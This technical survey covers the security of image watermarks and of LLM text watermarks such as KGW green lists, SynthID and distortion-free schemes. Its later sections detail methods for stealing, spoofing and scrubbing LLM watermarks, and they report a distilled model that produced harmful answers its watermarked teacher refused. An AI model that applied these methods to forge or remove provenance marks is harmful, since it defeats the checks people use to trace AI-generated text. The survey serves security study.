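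One such change doubles a carrier and halves its symbols. Fixing the length of the carriers rules it out. With a single carrier, this constraint makes the matrix invertible, and the error shrinks at the same rate as when the messages are known. The observer still cannot tell the carrier from its negative, since reversing the signs of both the carrier and its symbols leaves the mark unchanged.

With several carriers, the Fisher information matrix stays singular because the analysis treats the symbols as arbitrary numbers. An observer could then rotate all the carriers slightly within the space they span, rotate the symbols to compensate, and get the same marked images. Cayre and colleagues attribute the singularity to the unknown order and sign of the carriers, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Fisher information measures the effect of small changes, and swapping two carriers or reversing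 one is a large change.

Blind source separation, which is also used to pick out individual voices from several recordings of a crowded room, can rule out those rotations. If the symbols are independent of one another and do not follow a bell curve, only the true carriers split the mark into independent parts. Symbols of +1 and −1 are far from a bell curve, so the method works well on them. But the observer recovers the carriers only up to order and sign, because the images don't show which carrier belongs to the first bit or which of its two directions means 0.

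To quantify this case, Cayre and colleagues considered assuming that the opponent knows a few of the messages, which would settle the order and signs. They found the calculation cumbersome, so they used an approximation based on the one-carrier result instead. It gives Nc·σx²/(σa²γ²), which is the same level as for known messages when the symbols are ±1, a result they call "quite surprising".

The equality is easier to accept for long hosts. Once the observer has a rough estimate of a carrier, correlating it with thousands of samples recovers most of the symbols correctly, so the problem becomes close to the known-message one. However, the equality relies on an approximation when there are several carriers, whereas the known-message result is fully derived.

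#### Known originals

An observer who has the originals can subtract them from the watermarked images, leaving the mark without host noise. With Nc sufficiently varied messages, the differences span exactly the space that contains the carriers. Finding the individual carriers within that space again takes source separation. With ±1 symbols, a finite number of pairs allows exact recovery, and Cayre and colleagues cite a workable algorithm that needs more than Nc² pairs. The carriers' order and signs remain unknown here too.

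#### What the observer can still do

An attacker who knows the space that the carriers span can remove the mark without knowing their order or signs. Doërr and Dugelay (2004), in *Danger of Low-Dimensional Watermarking Subspaces*, pointed out that many watermarks made with one key lie in the same small space whatever the host. They showed that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can estimate this space quite easily.

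The observer can also tell whether two images carry the same message, since the same unknown order and signs apply to both. But the observer can't read the message without knowing the order and signs. Eight carriers allow about ten million combinations, and depending on which is used, one image could decode to any of the 256 possible eight-bit messages. A few images with known messages would be enough to find the right combination.

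For the same reason, the observer cannot write a message of their own choosing. They can more easily repeat an existing message, because errors in the carriers' order and sign cancel when the observer reads and writes with the same carriers. Cayre and colleagues mention a related threat, the copy attack, which transfers a mark from one piece of content to another. They leave it out of their security measure because they regard it as a flaw in how an application uses the mark.

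Not knowing the sign therefore prevents an outsider from reading a hidden name, but it does little to protect a mark that only shows that an image is watermarked. The detector in Broken Arrows, the watermark from the BOWS-2 contest, ignores the sign and accepts an image that points either along a secret direction or directly away from it.

#### Hiding the carriers from source separation

Source separation fails if more than one of the symbols follows a bell curve, so a designer can try to hide the pattern an observer needs. In 2007 Mathon, Cayre and Bas tested two such designs, natural watermarking and circular watermarking, on 2,000 holiday photographs. They compared the security, robustness and distortion of both designs with those of classical spread spectrum and an improved version of it.

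They concluded that key security was the highest class of security attainable in practice for images. At that level, the marked images fit a family of possible keys equally well, so an observer cannot identify the right one but may still learn which space contains the carriers.

This protection targets observers who do not know the messages. Researchers have since used marked images with known messages to estimate the keys of the more secure spread-spectrum designs also. A design may therefore hide its carriers from observers who lack the messages and still reveal them to someone who has them.

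### Tests of key estimation

In their companion paper, Cayre and colleagues ran simulations to check the theoretical levels. They used independent component analysis, a form of blind source separation, to recover secret carriers from observed data, so algorithms for exploiting the leak were already available when the theory appeared. *Watermarking security* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005), the journal article that followed, combines the theory and simulations.

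#### Broken Arrows

The BOWS-2 contest gave attackers a watermark that others had designed to withstand attack. In *Broken Arrows*, Furon and Bas (2008) describe how they varied the watermark and randomized the shape of its detection regions to improve security. The embedder took 258,048 numbers from each 512-by-512 image, and the detector was set to raise about three false alarms per million images.

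Bas and Westfeld (2009), in *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme*, then estimated the scheme's key instead of guessing it. Bas and Furon later used a similar strategy in their simulations of effective key length. They took the direction in which the marked signals varied most as their estimate of the secret direction. Averaging the signals would not have worked, because the embedder pushes some hosts one way along the secret direction and others the opposite way, and the two groups cancel out.

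In these simulations the host's power exceeded the mark's by 5 or 7 dB. Bas and Furon generated 100 million sets of observations, with up to about 14 marked signals in each. Effective key length fell sharply within that range, and it fell faster for Broken Arrows than for the rival design. Broken Arrows puts marked signals closer to the secret direction, so the signals vary less in all other directions, which makes the secret direction easier to identify.

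These results loosely fit the spread-spectrum theory. At 5 and 7 dB, the formula for a single carrier gives levels of about three and five observations, so we would expect a steep fall within the first 14. The comparison is rough because Broken Arrows adjusts its mark to each host and does not follow the simple additive model. The simulated marks, with about a third and a fifth of the host's power, were also far stronger than a mark at −20 dB, which has a hundredth.

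#### Hosts with related samples

Shterev and Dunson (2012), in *Bayesian Watermark Attacks*, say that the algorithms of Cayre's group and of Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González do not perform well on real photographs, whose neighbouring parts tend to resemble each other. This is probably because the algorithms look for unusual patterns of variation and can mistake a photograph's own strong patterns for the carriers.

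Shterev and Dunson studied a simpler watermark that adds one secret pattern to a block of pixels to encode a 1 and leaves the block unchanged to encode a 0. Their observer does not know the message and has no access to the detector. Their method estimates the message, the secret pattern and the statistical structure of the host together, using each estimate to improve the others. This is a watermarked-only attack, which is harder to carry out than a known-message attack.

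In one experiment, they generated 4,096 blocks of 64 samples with related values and embedded the mark in about half of them at 30 dB below the host. They report a good estimate of the secret pattern. Across synthetic and real images, they report recovering a large part of the message and a very accurate version of the pattern. They tried two ways of doing the calculation, which performed about equally well. The slower one took about six minutes and the faster one less than a minute, so the attack required too little computation to deter an attacker on this scale.

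Their equations also support the corrected information matrix for a constant mark. Once the method has decided which n₁ blocks contain the pattern, the data add n₁ times the inverse of the host's covariance matrix to the precision of the pattern estimate, without a factor of ¼. The formula implies that the observer learns the pattern faster where the host varies little, because the host hides the mark poorly there.

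The experiment also shows that a single block of an image can serve as an observation. Its 4,096 blocks of eight by eight pixels would fill one image of 512 by 512 pixels. If an embedder repeats its pattern in every block, one large photograph can supply thousands of observations. A level of 800 would then offer much less protection than it seems to, although neighbouring blocks resemble each other, so they are not the independent observations the theory assumes.

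### A spread-spectrum watermark from 2026

Most current image watermarks use one neural network to add the mark and another to read it. The designer trains the two together without specifying a carrier. In August 2026, Song, Cao and colleagues put explicit carriers back into such a system in *SpreadMark*. They had measured nine existing watermarks and found that in all of them each message bit affects only a small share of the image. They hypothesized that this made the marks easy to remove, but did not claim to have demonstrated it.

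SpreadMark gives each of its 30 message bits a secret random pattern, called a codeword, that covers the whole image. The embedder adds or subtracts each codeword according to its bit, divides the sum by the square root of the number of bits and scales the result. This is the same as the 2005 model except for the terminology. The codewords' squared samples average 1, as the 2005 formula requires. SpreadMark also adds a second signal, which a neural network computes from the image and the message.

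Song and colleagues tested SpreadMark on 500 images from each of two collections, COCO and DIV2K, with a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. After an attack that redrew each image with an image generator, SpreadMark was still detectable in 77% of the COCO images, compared with 61% for StegaStamp, the best of the nine other watermarks tested. On DIV2K, SpreadMark was detectable in 60% of the images and StegaStamp in 66%. Blurring or cropping the image made SpreadMark undetectable in most cases.

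None of these attacks used knowledge of the codewords. The study's closest test of an informed attacker gave the attacker access to the whole detector, including the codewords. Detection on COCO fell to zero at the standard watermark strength but remained at 98% with a stronger, more visible watermark. These results set a rough upper limit on what an attacker could achieve by learning the codewords alone, because the attacker in the test also had the neural part of the detector.

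SpreadMark uses one set of codewords, fixed during training, for every image. Song and colleagues say they assume the set stays secret and did not test this. They did not try known-message attacks, estimating codewords across images, or copying marks, and they say their results are not evidence of security against any of these.

Their mathematical guarantee does not cover such attacks either, because it limits only the damage from a disturbance that is statistically independent of the codewords. In a 128-by-128 image, a disturbance aligned with one codeword can shift the reading of that codeword's bit about 128 times as far as an unaligned disturbance of the same size typically does.

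Song and colleagues suspect that spreading each bit widely has a drawback as well as a benefit, because every marked image then exposes more of the code. The 2005 theory only partly supports this concern. If two fixed patterns have the same total energy, the one spread over more pixels is fainter at each pixel, and an observer needs more images to estimate it equally well. The greater weakness is probably that SpreadMark's 30 codewords never change, whereas a mark that a network computes afresh for each image may have no common pattern for an observer to accumulate.

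Putting SpreadMark's settings into the 2005 formula would not give a reliable count of the images an attacker would need, because the neural signal changes with the image and the message, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. SpreadMark's designers call this number "the open question", and they say the most important next steps are changing the codebook and using several keys at once.

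## What the secret is in a token watermark

The most widely studied text watermark is KGW, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues published in 2023. Its embedder adds a weak secret pattern to a long list of numbers, much as a spread-spectrum embedder does, so it is the natural design to compare with the image model.

### The green-list rule

For each new token, the embedder and the model go through four steps:

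1. The embedder combines the provider's key with the last few tokens of the text. The number of tokens it uses is the context window, h.
2. It uses the result to pick a fraction γ of the vocabulary. These tokens form the green list, and the rest form the red list.
3. It adds a bias, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. The model converts the logits into probabilities and samples a token as usual.

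In the spread-spectrum formula, γ stood for the embedding strength. Papers on text watermarks use γ for the size of the green list and δ for the strength.

*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) describes how the list is chosen. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, turns each token in the window into a number. The embedder combines these numbers, for instance by taking the smallest, and multiplies the result by the secret key. The choice of list looks random, but the same key and context always give the same list, so the detector can rebuild it later.

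KGW-1 uses a window of one token and KGW-4 a window of four. Unigram, a later design, has no window, so the same green list applies to every token in every text.

To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. Adding δ to a logit therefore multiplies that token's weight by e^δ. If the green tokens had a combined probability of a before the bias, their probability afterwards is

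a′ = e^δ·a / (1 + (e^δ − 1)·a),

as Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, prove. Suppose δ is 2, so that e^δ is about 7.39, and half of the probability was on green tokens. The green share then rises to 3.69/4.19, or 0.88. The green tokens keep their proportions to one another, so a sensible green word is still far more likely than an absurd one.

### Counting green tokens

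The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens, and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The numerator is the green-token count minus the count expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation the count would have if each token were independently green with probability γ.

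In a passage of 200 tokens, chance would again make about 100 green. At a green share of 0.88, a marked passage contains 176 green tokens, which gives z = 76/7.07 = 10.7. A detector that flags anything above z = 4 would flag a passage of this length with 129 green tokens, so the marked passage could lose 47 of its 76 extra green tokens and still be flagged.

Nobody can describe the statistics of all unmarked text, which includes the writing of every person and every other model. Wang and colleagues explain that the test avoids this problem because the lists are unrelated to the text. Any writer who doesn't use the key should choose a green token with probability γ.

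The share of green tokens in human text equals γ on average over possible keys, but it can differ for a particular key. If Unigram's single green list happens to include "the" and "of", the share in ordinary English will be higher than γ. Carmona and colleagues' formula uses the share in human text, which they treat as only approximately equal to γ.

### Why predictable text carries less of the mark

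The bias has little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% is divided evenly between green and red. If the likely token is green, the green share rises from 0.995 to 0.999. If it is red, the green share rises from 0.005 to 0.036. Each case is equally likely, so the average green share is about 0.52, compared with 0.88 when the choice was open. Two hundred such tokens would contain only three or four extra green ones, and z would be about 0.5.

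Wang and colleagues' formula assumes that the model spreads its probability thinly over a large vocabulary, so every green list holds close to a fraction γ of that probability. They report that the formula closely matches the green shares they measured on several models and datasets. But the formula gives an upper limit on the average green share, and the share is well below that limit where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

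Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of its watermark, but in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a reader that most code should still offer plenty of choice in variable names, in spacing, and in whether to write a+b or b+a.

Predictable tokens are also of little use to an observer who wants to learn the key. If the model would have written "Mathematica" after "Principia" regardless of which words were on the green list, its appearance is almost no evidence of whether the word is green. Detecting the watermark and recovering the lists therefore both depend on the less predictable tokens.

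### The image model and the text model, part by part

| | Spread-spectrum image watermark | Green-list text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Numbers extracted from the image | The model's unmarked next-token distribution |
| Secret pattern | Carriers | Green lists |
| Source of the pattern | Seed | The provider's key, with the context |
| Embedding | Adds the carriers to the host samples | Adds δ to the logits of green tokens |
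| What an observer usually sees | Every marked sample | One token drawn from the marked distribution |
| Detection | Adds up agreement with the carriers | Counts tokens on the lists |

The match with image watermarks is nearly exact up to the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adding a bias of δ to the green tokens is equivalent to adding δ/2 to the green ones and subtracting δ/2 from the red ones. The green list is then a carrier of +1s and −1s, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. Shen and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at more than 50,000 tokens.

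The secret that matters is the lists rather than the provider's key, just as Cayre and colleagues treated the carriers rather than the seed as the key. *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) points out that different hidden shuffles of the vocabulary can produce the same green list. An attacker cannot work out from the outputs which of these shuffles was used, and does not need to.

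The comparison weakens once the model samples a token. A marked image contains a noisy measurement of every sample of the carrier, but a sampled token is evidence of little more than whether that token is green. Suppose the model had many possible next tokens, none very likely, and the bias was 2. An observer who sees one chosen should raise the probability that it is green from 0.5 to 0.88, but learns almost nothing about the other 50,000 tokens.

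Batorski and colleagues show that the ratio of marked to unmarked probability takes only two values in a given context, one for green tokens and one for red. An observer who sees both sets of probabilities, and not just the words, can therefore tell every token's color in that context. Security results for text watermarks are hard to interpret unless we know whether the attacker saw probabilities or only words.

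In the image model, the host averages out over many images. A language model strongly favors some words over others, and averaging over many texts does not remove that bias. If a word often follows "the weather was", it may be green or it may be a common word for weather. To tell which, the observer needs unmarked text or the unmarked model for comparison. An observer of a constant image mark likewise needs unmarked images when the host's mean is not zero.

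### One list or many

Unigram is the token watermark most similar to a constant image mark. Every token in every output is evidence about the same green list, so an attacker doesn't have to sort tokens by context first.

KGW-1 has a separate list for each preceding token, so it can have about 50,000 lists, and each observed token is evidence about only one of them. KGW-4 has 50,000 to the fourth power possible contexts, or about six billion billion. Shen and colleagues say the number of samples needed for statistical spoofing grows as the vocabulary size to the power h. This describes how the difficulty scales and is not a literal count, because most sequences of four tokens never occur in sensible writing.

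Splitting the evidence among more contexts has much the same effect as splitting an image mark's power among more carriers. Doubling the number of equally common contexts leaves each list's bias unchanged but halves the number of tokens that provide evidence about that list. An observer of a text has the advantage of seeing the context, so they can always tell which tokens share a list, even when they don't know the list.

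A watermark can have fewer secrets than contexts. The version of KGW that takes the smallest hash value in the window has at most one list per hash value. Shen and colleagues tested versions with only 16 hash values, so the billions of four-token contexts shared at most 16 lists.

Some designs use something other than the last few tokens as context. Carmona and colleagues list SIR, which uses the meaning of the preceding text, and SemStamp, which works on whole sentences. SemStamp divides a map of sentence meanings into regions and rewrites each sentence until it falls into an allowed one. Its secret is the set of allowed regions, so counting individual words would not reveal it.

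### Evidence that accumulates unevenly

In the image theory, information grows in proportion to the number of images because the images are independent and each is equally informative about the same carriers, but text meets neither condition.

Wang and colleagues trace how dependence between tokens affects the green count. Each token changes the model's internal state, which changes later tokens and so whether they are green. They assume that this influence fades at a steady rate, and they account for what remains with a constant that widens the expected spread of the count. For unmarked text, they also assume that the lists at different positions are independent, which is false when a context recurs because the same list is then used again.

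Repeated contexts can mislead the detector. If an unmarked text repeats a phrase ten times, and the phrase happens to be green, the detector counts one coincidence ten times. An observer, though, needs repeated contexts, because the only way to confirm a guess about a list is to see two draws from it.

Information can add up across tokens even when they depend on each other. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, and the Fisher information can be split in the same way. But an observer needs to know the model's unmarked probabilities to use this. The amount of information also varies from token to token, so the total isn't proportional to the length of the text. A token that was nearly certain adds almost nothing, while one that had several plausible alternatives adds more, but only about the current list.

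Contexts also recur unevenly. Any large collection of English will contain thousands of tokens that follow "the" and perhaps none that follow a rare surname. The 2005 definition of the security level adds up the error limits for all the unknown quantities, so contexts that hardly ever occur would make the sum enormous, and one that never occurs would make it infinite. Yet an observer who knew only the lists that follow common words might know enough to tamper with most sentences. A useful measure for text would have to weight each list by how often its context occurs.

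Separate texts are linked as well. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) studies a scheme in which the key colours whole sequences green or red. It notes that a provider must reuse one fixed key to be able to detect the watermark later, which makes the green probabilities of different texts depend on each other. This dependence disappears once the key is known, as it does for images that share a carrier. For an outsider, the dependence is the leak, because one text is informative about another only when the provider used the same key for both.

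### What counts as a known message

Most token watermarks carry no message, so the nearest equivalent to a known message is knowing that every text in a collection is marked and that they all share the same key. An observer who gets answers directly from a provider that marks everything knows that the answers are marked. Whether they share a key depends on the provider not changing keys.

An ordinary collection of marked text is more like the known-message case in images than the watermarked-only case, even though the observer has only the text. When the messages in marked images are unknown, an observer can recover the carriers only up to order and sign, which protects them a little. A text watermark with no message lacks this ambiguity. In the image theory, a constant mark also has the same security level as a single carrier with known messages, so the two can be treated as equivalent.

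Estimating the lists is harder with text from the open web, because some of it is human writing, some comes from other models, and people have edited much of the rest. The observer has to work out which passages are marked at the same time. Shterev and Dunson's image attack dealt with a similar problem, since their embedder left the blocks that encoded a 0 unmarked.

#### Watermarks with real messages

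Multi-bit watermarks hide a message, typically the identifier of the account that requested the text. In the construction Batorski and colleagues describe, the key and the context together divide the vocabulary into two colours and select one position in the message. The bit at that position determines which colour's tokens become the green list.

Changing the bit therefore swaps the green and red lists. If the pattern is written as a carrier of +1s and −1s, changing the bit reverses every sign, exactly as it does in a spread-spectrum carrier. A customer who knows an account's identifier has a known message exactly as image watermarking theory defines it.

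But an attacker who knows the message still doesn't know which of its bits is in use at a given token. A spread-spectrum image carries every bit at once, each on its own carrier, whereas this watermark uses one bit at a time, chosen using the secret key. Someone with a single account can learn which tokens the watermark favours after a given context without learning which bit of the identifier was responsible. Batorski and colleagues use several accounts with different identifiers to narrow down which bit it was.

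#### Known originals

The known-original attack has no direct counterpart in text, because there is no unmarked original. The model would have written something different on another run. Aaronson makes this point against critics who say that watermarking alters a document. He describes the document before sampling as "only ever a cloud of probabilities".

The unmarked probabilities are the true host, and whether anyone can see them depends on the provider. If a service runs an open-weight model, anyone can download the model and calculate the probabilities. Batorski and colleagues regard their attack, which needs the base model, as a direct threat to such services but an insider threat to closed ones.

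### Observers who can ask for text

All three attacks that Cayre and colleagues analysed assume an observer who studies whatever marked content is available. The cases they left for later, such as thumbnails and pooled copies of a film, also involve content that someone else chose to mark. But a customer of a language model can ask for particular text. Cryptographers have long called this a chosen-plaintext attack, and the 2005 classification has no equivalent.

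By prompting the model, an observer can make a context recur as often as they are willing to pay for, even if it would appear only once in a million words of ordinary output. This can remove the main obstacle to learning lists that depend on context. The number of possible contexts then protects the watermark less than it would against someone who only reads the output, although the observer still has to choose which lists are worth learning.

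Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, define each attack partly by the access it requires. They compare five methods of watermark stealing, which learn a usable approximation of a watermark's secret preferences from watermarked outputs. Two of the five query the model online, and one of those also uses the model's token scores. Two others need no live queries, prompts or scores. A count of "samples" means something different in each case, so comparing the counts without considering access would be misleading.

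*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) shows that outsiders can estimate the size of the context window by querying the model, even if the provider has not published it. This is another reason to count only the lists as secret.

### Watermarks that change the draw

The other large family of text watermarks uses the key to draw each token instead of changing the token probabilities. Carmona and colleagues place Google's and OpenAI's watermarks in this family, and Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Aaronson traces SynthID to a scheme he worked out at OpenAI in 2022.

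#### SynthID's tournament

SynthID draws candidate tokens from the model's unmarked distribution and makes them compete in pairs. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair wins. Winners advance to another round with new scores until one token is left. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether the tokens in a text score higher than expected by chance.

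The secret key determines each word's score, as a tournament with one round and two candidates shows. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. Two candidates are drawn independently, and the one with the higher score wins. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 0.75. If the scores are the other way round, its probability is 0.25. If they are equal, it is 0.5. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the average over all keys is 0.5, the same as without a watermark.

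People who call such a watermark distortion-free usually mean that it is so on that average over keys. But a provider uses one key at a time, and under that key this context may favour "overcast" each time it appears. *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that a scheme can be perfectly distortion-free on average and still be far from distortion-free under any single key. The proof concerns a detector that holds the key, so it does not show that an outsider can find such a preference.

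An observer who knows that the text is marked learns a little about the key from each draw. In the example, seeing "overcast" once raises the probability that the word scored 1 from 0.5 to 0.625. Output that looks exactly like unmarked content can therefore still leak its key, as the substitution watermark's output does to an observer who knows the messages.

The secret is therefore a table of context-dependent scores, similar to a set of green lists. Aaronson describes his scheme as favouring certain short sequences of tokens over others, regardless of the prompt or the model's probabilities. SynthID's scores depend on several preceding tokens, so its evidence is split among contexts much as it is in KGW-4.

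#### Reused key sequences

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design whose random numbers do not depend on the context. The embedder has a long secret list of random numbers. It starts at a random place in the list and uses one number to draw each token. The detector looks for a stretch of the list that fits the text unusually well.

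The secret in this design is finite, and the provider reuses it constantly. A longer list would repeat less often, but the detector would have more to search. *WaterPool* (2024) explains that such designs limit the number of possible keys to keep the search manageable, and describes Unigram, which has a single fixed key, as the extreme case.

This watermark's secret is the most like a spread-spectrum carrier of the text watermarks discussed here, because it is a fixed list of real numbers that an observer can estimate more and more closely. The unknown starting place complicates the estimate, as unknown message symbols do for images. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) found in simulations that the average error in the estimated numbers tended to fall with more samples, and that longer texts and more possible starting places made estimation harder.

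### Theory for text

No published paper appears to have used Fisher information, equivocation or effective key length to calculate how quickly an observer learns the key of a token watermark. The closest work uses the same mathematics for other purposes.

In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a marked text reveals about which user produced it. Each user has a separate key, and the decoder holds all the keys and knows the model's unmarked probabilities. For distortion-free marks and unedited text, identifying the user takes about log(N/δ)/h tokens, where N is the number of users, δ/N is the accepted chance of naming any particular innocent user, and h is the average unpredictability of a token, not the context window. With a million users, δ at one in a thousand and two bits of unpredictability per token, this is about 15 tokens.

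That is mutual information between a secret and a text, as in the equivocation formula, but here the decoder already has the keys and must identify which one applies. In the distortion-free scheme that Li and colleagues use for their proof, someone without the keys can learn nothing about the user from the same text. They do not consider an outsider who collects many texts made with one key and tries to recover the key.

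*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) derives how much secret key an embedder needs to hide a message while keeping the text statistically close to unmarked text. The key must contain roughly as many bits as the text reveals about the message and key together, a condition that resembles Shannon's rule for perfect encryption. If each token reveals a fixed amount, the required key grows with the length of the text. A provider that uses one short key for millions of answers cannot meet this condition indefinitely.

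Equivocation suits green lists better than carriers because green lists are finite, but calculating it directly for an outside observer requires first deciding what counts as the key. One option is the provider's key, a number of perhaps 128 bits. Each marked token makes some keys less likely than others, so in principle a modest amount of text would single out the right one, although nobody could search through that many keys. The equivocation would therefore fall to nearly zero early on for both KGW-4 and Unigram, and would not show which is easier to attack. The lists themselves, treated as if they were independent and random, are a better choice because an observer can estimate them without searching for the number that generated them.

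Effective key length would probably be the easiest of the three measures to apply to text, because it requires only the probability that a guessed key works. In their forgery experiments, Carmona and colleagues ran a control close to the necessary test, in which a forger steered text towards a random list instead of a learned one. They used it to check how much the real forger had learned, but did not convert the result into a key length.

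## What observers have learned about token watermarks from outputs

An observer can learn a good deal about a green list by counting words. If a word appears more often in marked text than in comparable unmarked text, it is probably on the green list. Most published attacks that learn which tokens a watermark boosts rely on some version of this comparison.

### Comparing frequencies

If half of the model's probability in a given context falls on green tokens, a green-list watermark with a bias of 2 makes each green token about 1.76 times as likely and each red token about 0.24 times as likely. A token that follows this context 100 times in unmarked text should therefore follow it about 176 times in the same amount of marked text if it is green, and about 24 times if it is red.

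An observer can recover a constant image mark in a similar way, by averaging many marked pictures and subtracting the average of similar unmarked ones. The text watermark multiplies probabilities rather than adding to samples, so the observer divides by the unmarked probabilities, which is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms. The natural logarithms of the two ratios above, 0.57 and −1.43, differ by 2, the size of the bias.

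The unmarked text has to be comparable to the marked text. If the marked texts are about weather and the unmarked ones are about cooking, "overcast" will look green even if it is not.

Observers learn a partial list of the watermark's preferences, but not the seed. If a word never appears after a given context, they have no evidence about its colour there. They also can't infer it from the list for an unrelated context, because a hash function chooses the lists.

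The first attempts to forge watermarked text were laborious. According to *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times in 2023 to learn which pairs of tokens it favoured, then wrote the forged text by hand. They covered only 181 common words.

### Watermark stealing in 2024

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the comparison and measured how much damage it could do. Their attacker could read complete answers from a watermarked chat model but had no token probabilities, detector access, or unmarked text from the same model. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knew everything about the watermark except its key. The attacker took unmarked text from a different model, and the mismatch made no meaningful difference. An observer of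 text can therefore work with unmarked text that reasonably resembles the true host.

The attacker collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each. At ChatGPT's prices at the time, this would have cost $42, hence the paper's claim of "under $50". In the test that varied the number of answers, success levelled off at around 10,000.

The attacker used these answers to build a table scoring how strongly the watermark seemed to favour each token in each context. To spoof the watermark, the attacker generated new text with their own model, making high-scoring tokens more likely. To scrub it, the attacker reworded marked text with a paraphrasing model called DIPPER, making those tokens less likely.

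A spoof counted as a success only if a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 judged the writing good enough. Scrubbing succeeded only if the same detector did not flag the text and the text kept its meaning. The ranges below cover two victim models and two sets of prompts.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens in the window | Spoofing | Scrubbing by DIPPER alone | Scrubbing with learned scores |
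|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| KGW-Soft | 1 | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| KGW-Hard | 1 | 89–97% | – | – |
| KGW2-SelfHash | 3 | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| KGW2-Sum | 3 | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

KGW-Soft is the ordinary green-list rule with a one-token window, and KGW-Hard forbids red tokens. The scrubbing tests left out KGW-Hard because it could not reliably produce good text.

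The paper's best-known figure, an average success rate above 80% for both spoofing and scrubbing, is for SelfHash. Jovanović and colleagues focused on SelfHash because earlier work had recommended it as the best variant and considered it safe from spoofing.

An observer has less to learn about SelfHash than its context of three preceding tokens suggests. For each candidate token, the embedder hashes the three preceding tokens and the candidate itself, then combines the smallest of the four results with the candidate's own hash and the key. The candidate's colour therefore depends on the candidate and at most one preceding token. Many different three-token contexts share that one token, so an observer can pool the evidence from all of them. When Jovanović and colleagues removed this pooling from their attack, average spoofing success fell from around 80% to below 50% with the same 30,000 answers.

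KGW2-Sum is a better test of a long window because it adds up the three hashes, so all of them affect the result. Spoofing succeeded less often on KGW2-Sum, but still in more than half of cases. The attack itself may explain some of the drop, since Jovanović and colleagues designed several of its features for SelfHash and expected a more specific attack to do better. None of the five watermarks has a window longer than three tokens, so these figures don't cover KGW-4.

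### Attacks that recover an explicit list

An attacker can use a table of scores for both spoofing and scrubbing without determining which tokens are green. Li and colleagues classify such a table as an implicit result, as opposed to an explicit one such as a list of green tokens or a map of each token's colour.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Watermarks of Large Language Models via Mixed Integer Programming*, recover an explicit list of green tokens by treating the detector's rule as a set of constraints. Every marked passage must contain more green tokens than the detector's threshold, and every unmarked passage must contain fewer, so each passage rules out some possible lists. They use integer programming, a method for finding the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints, to search for the smallest list that fits all the passages.

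The reasoning is much like that in the bit-substitution example with known messages, where each further piece ruled out false positions. It also helps with words that are common in both marked and unmarked text, which counting handles poorly. In one version of the attack, the attacker can query the detector and knows its threshold. In another, the attacker has only collected text. The method suits Unigram best, because every passage constrains the same list, but it extends to watermarks with several lists.

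*Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions* (2024), by Wu and Chandrasekaran, describes a more direct attack. The attacker queries the watermarked model to learn the colours of particular tokens, then replaces green ones with others. The attacker needs live access to the model but not token probabilities, and learns only the colours needed for the text at hand. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the attack requires further queries for each token the attacker generates.

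*De-mark* (2024) also queries the model directly. It estimates the strength of the bias and the red and green lists without knowing the watermark's parameters beforehand. In one of its two access settings, the attacker sees the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. In the other, the attacker has to infer preferences from how often each token appears across repeated answers. The first is closer to measuring a marked image, since a single reply reveals something about many tokens at once.

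### Training a model to imitate the mark

An observer can also skip the lists and train a second model on marked text until it produces the watermark by itself. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. The student's knowledge of the watermark is spread across its weights, so the observer gets a working copy of the preferences but no list to inspect.

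Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tried two forms of distillation. The first trained the student model on the teacher's full watermarked probabilities at every step. The second trained it only on finished text, which is all an ordinary customer could collect, using 640,000 passages of 256 tokens each. Both forms worked on watermarks with simple, strong token preferences.

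They also ran a small spoofing experiment. The victim was a Llama 2 chat model with a one-token window, and it refused every harmful request in the test. The student, trained on the victim's harmless answers, gave harmful responses to 71% of the requests. Half of those responses had watermark scores that unmarked text would reach no more than about one time in 500. This suggests a watermark, but a detector set to one false alarm in a thousand would have missed more than half of them. The responses were long, with a median of 593 tokens, and 200-token extracts gave much weaker evidence.

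*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds a step after the student is trained. The attacker compares the student with the version from before training and treats the average difference as an estimate of the watermark. The attacker then adds that difference to the output scores of an unwatermarked model. The comparison is again meant to cancel the host, but it uses two versions of one model instead of two collections of text. The attacker doesn't need the victim's probabilities or any knowledge of the scheme.

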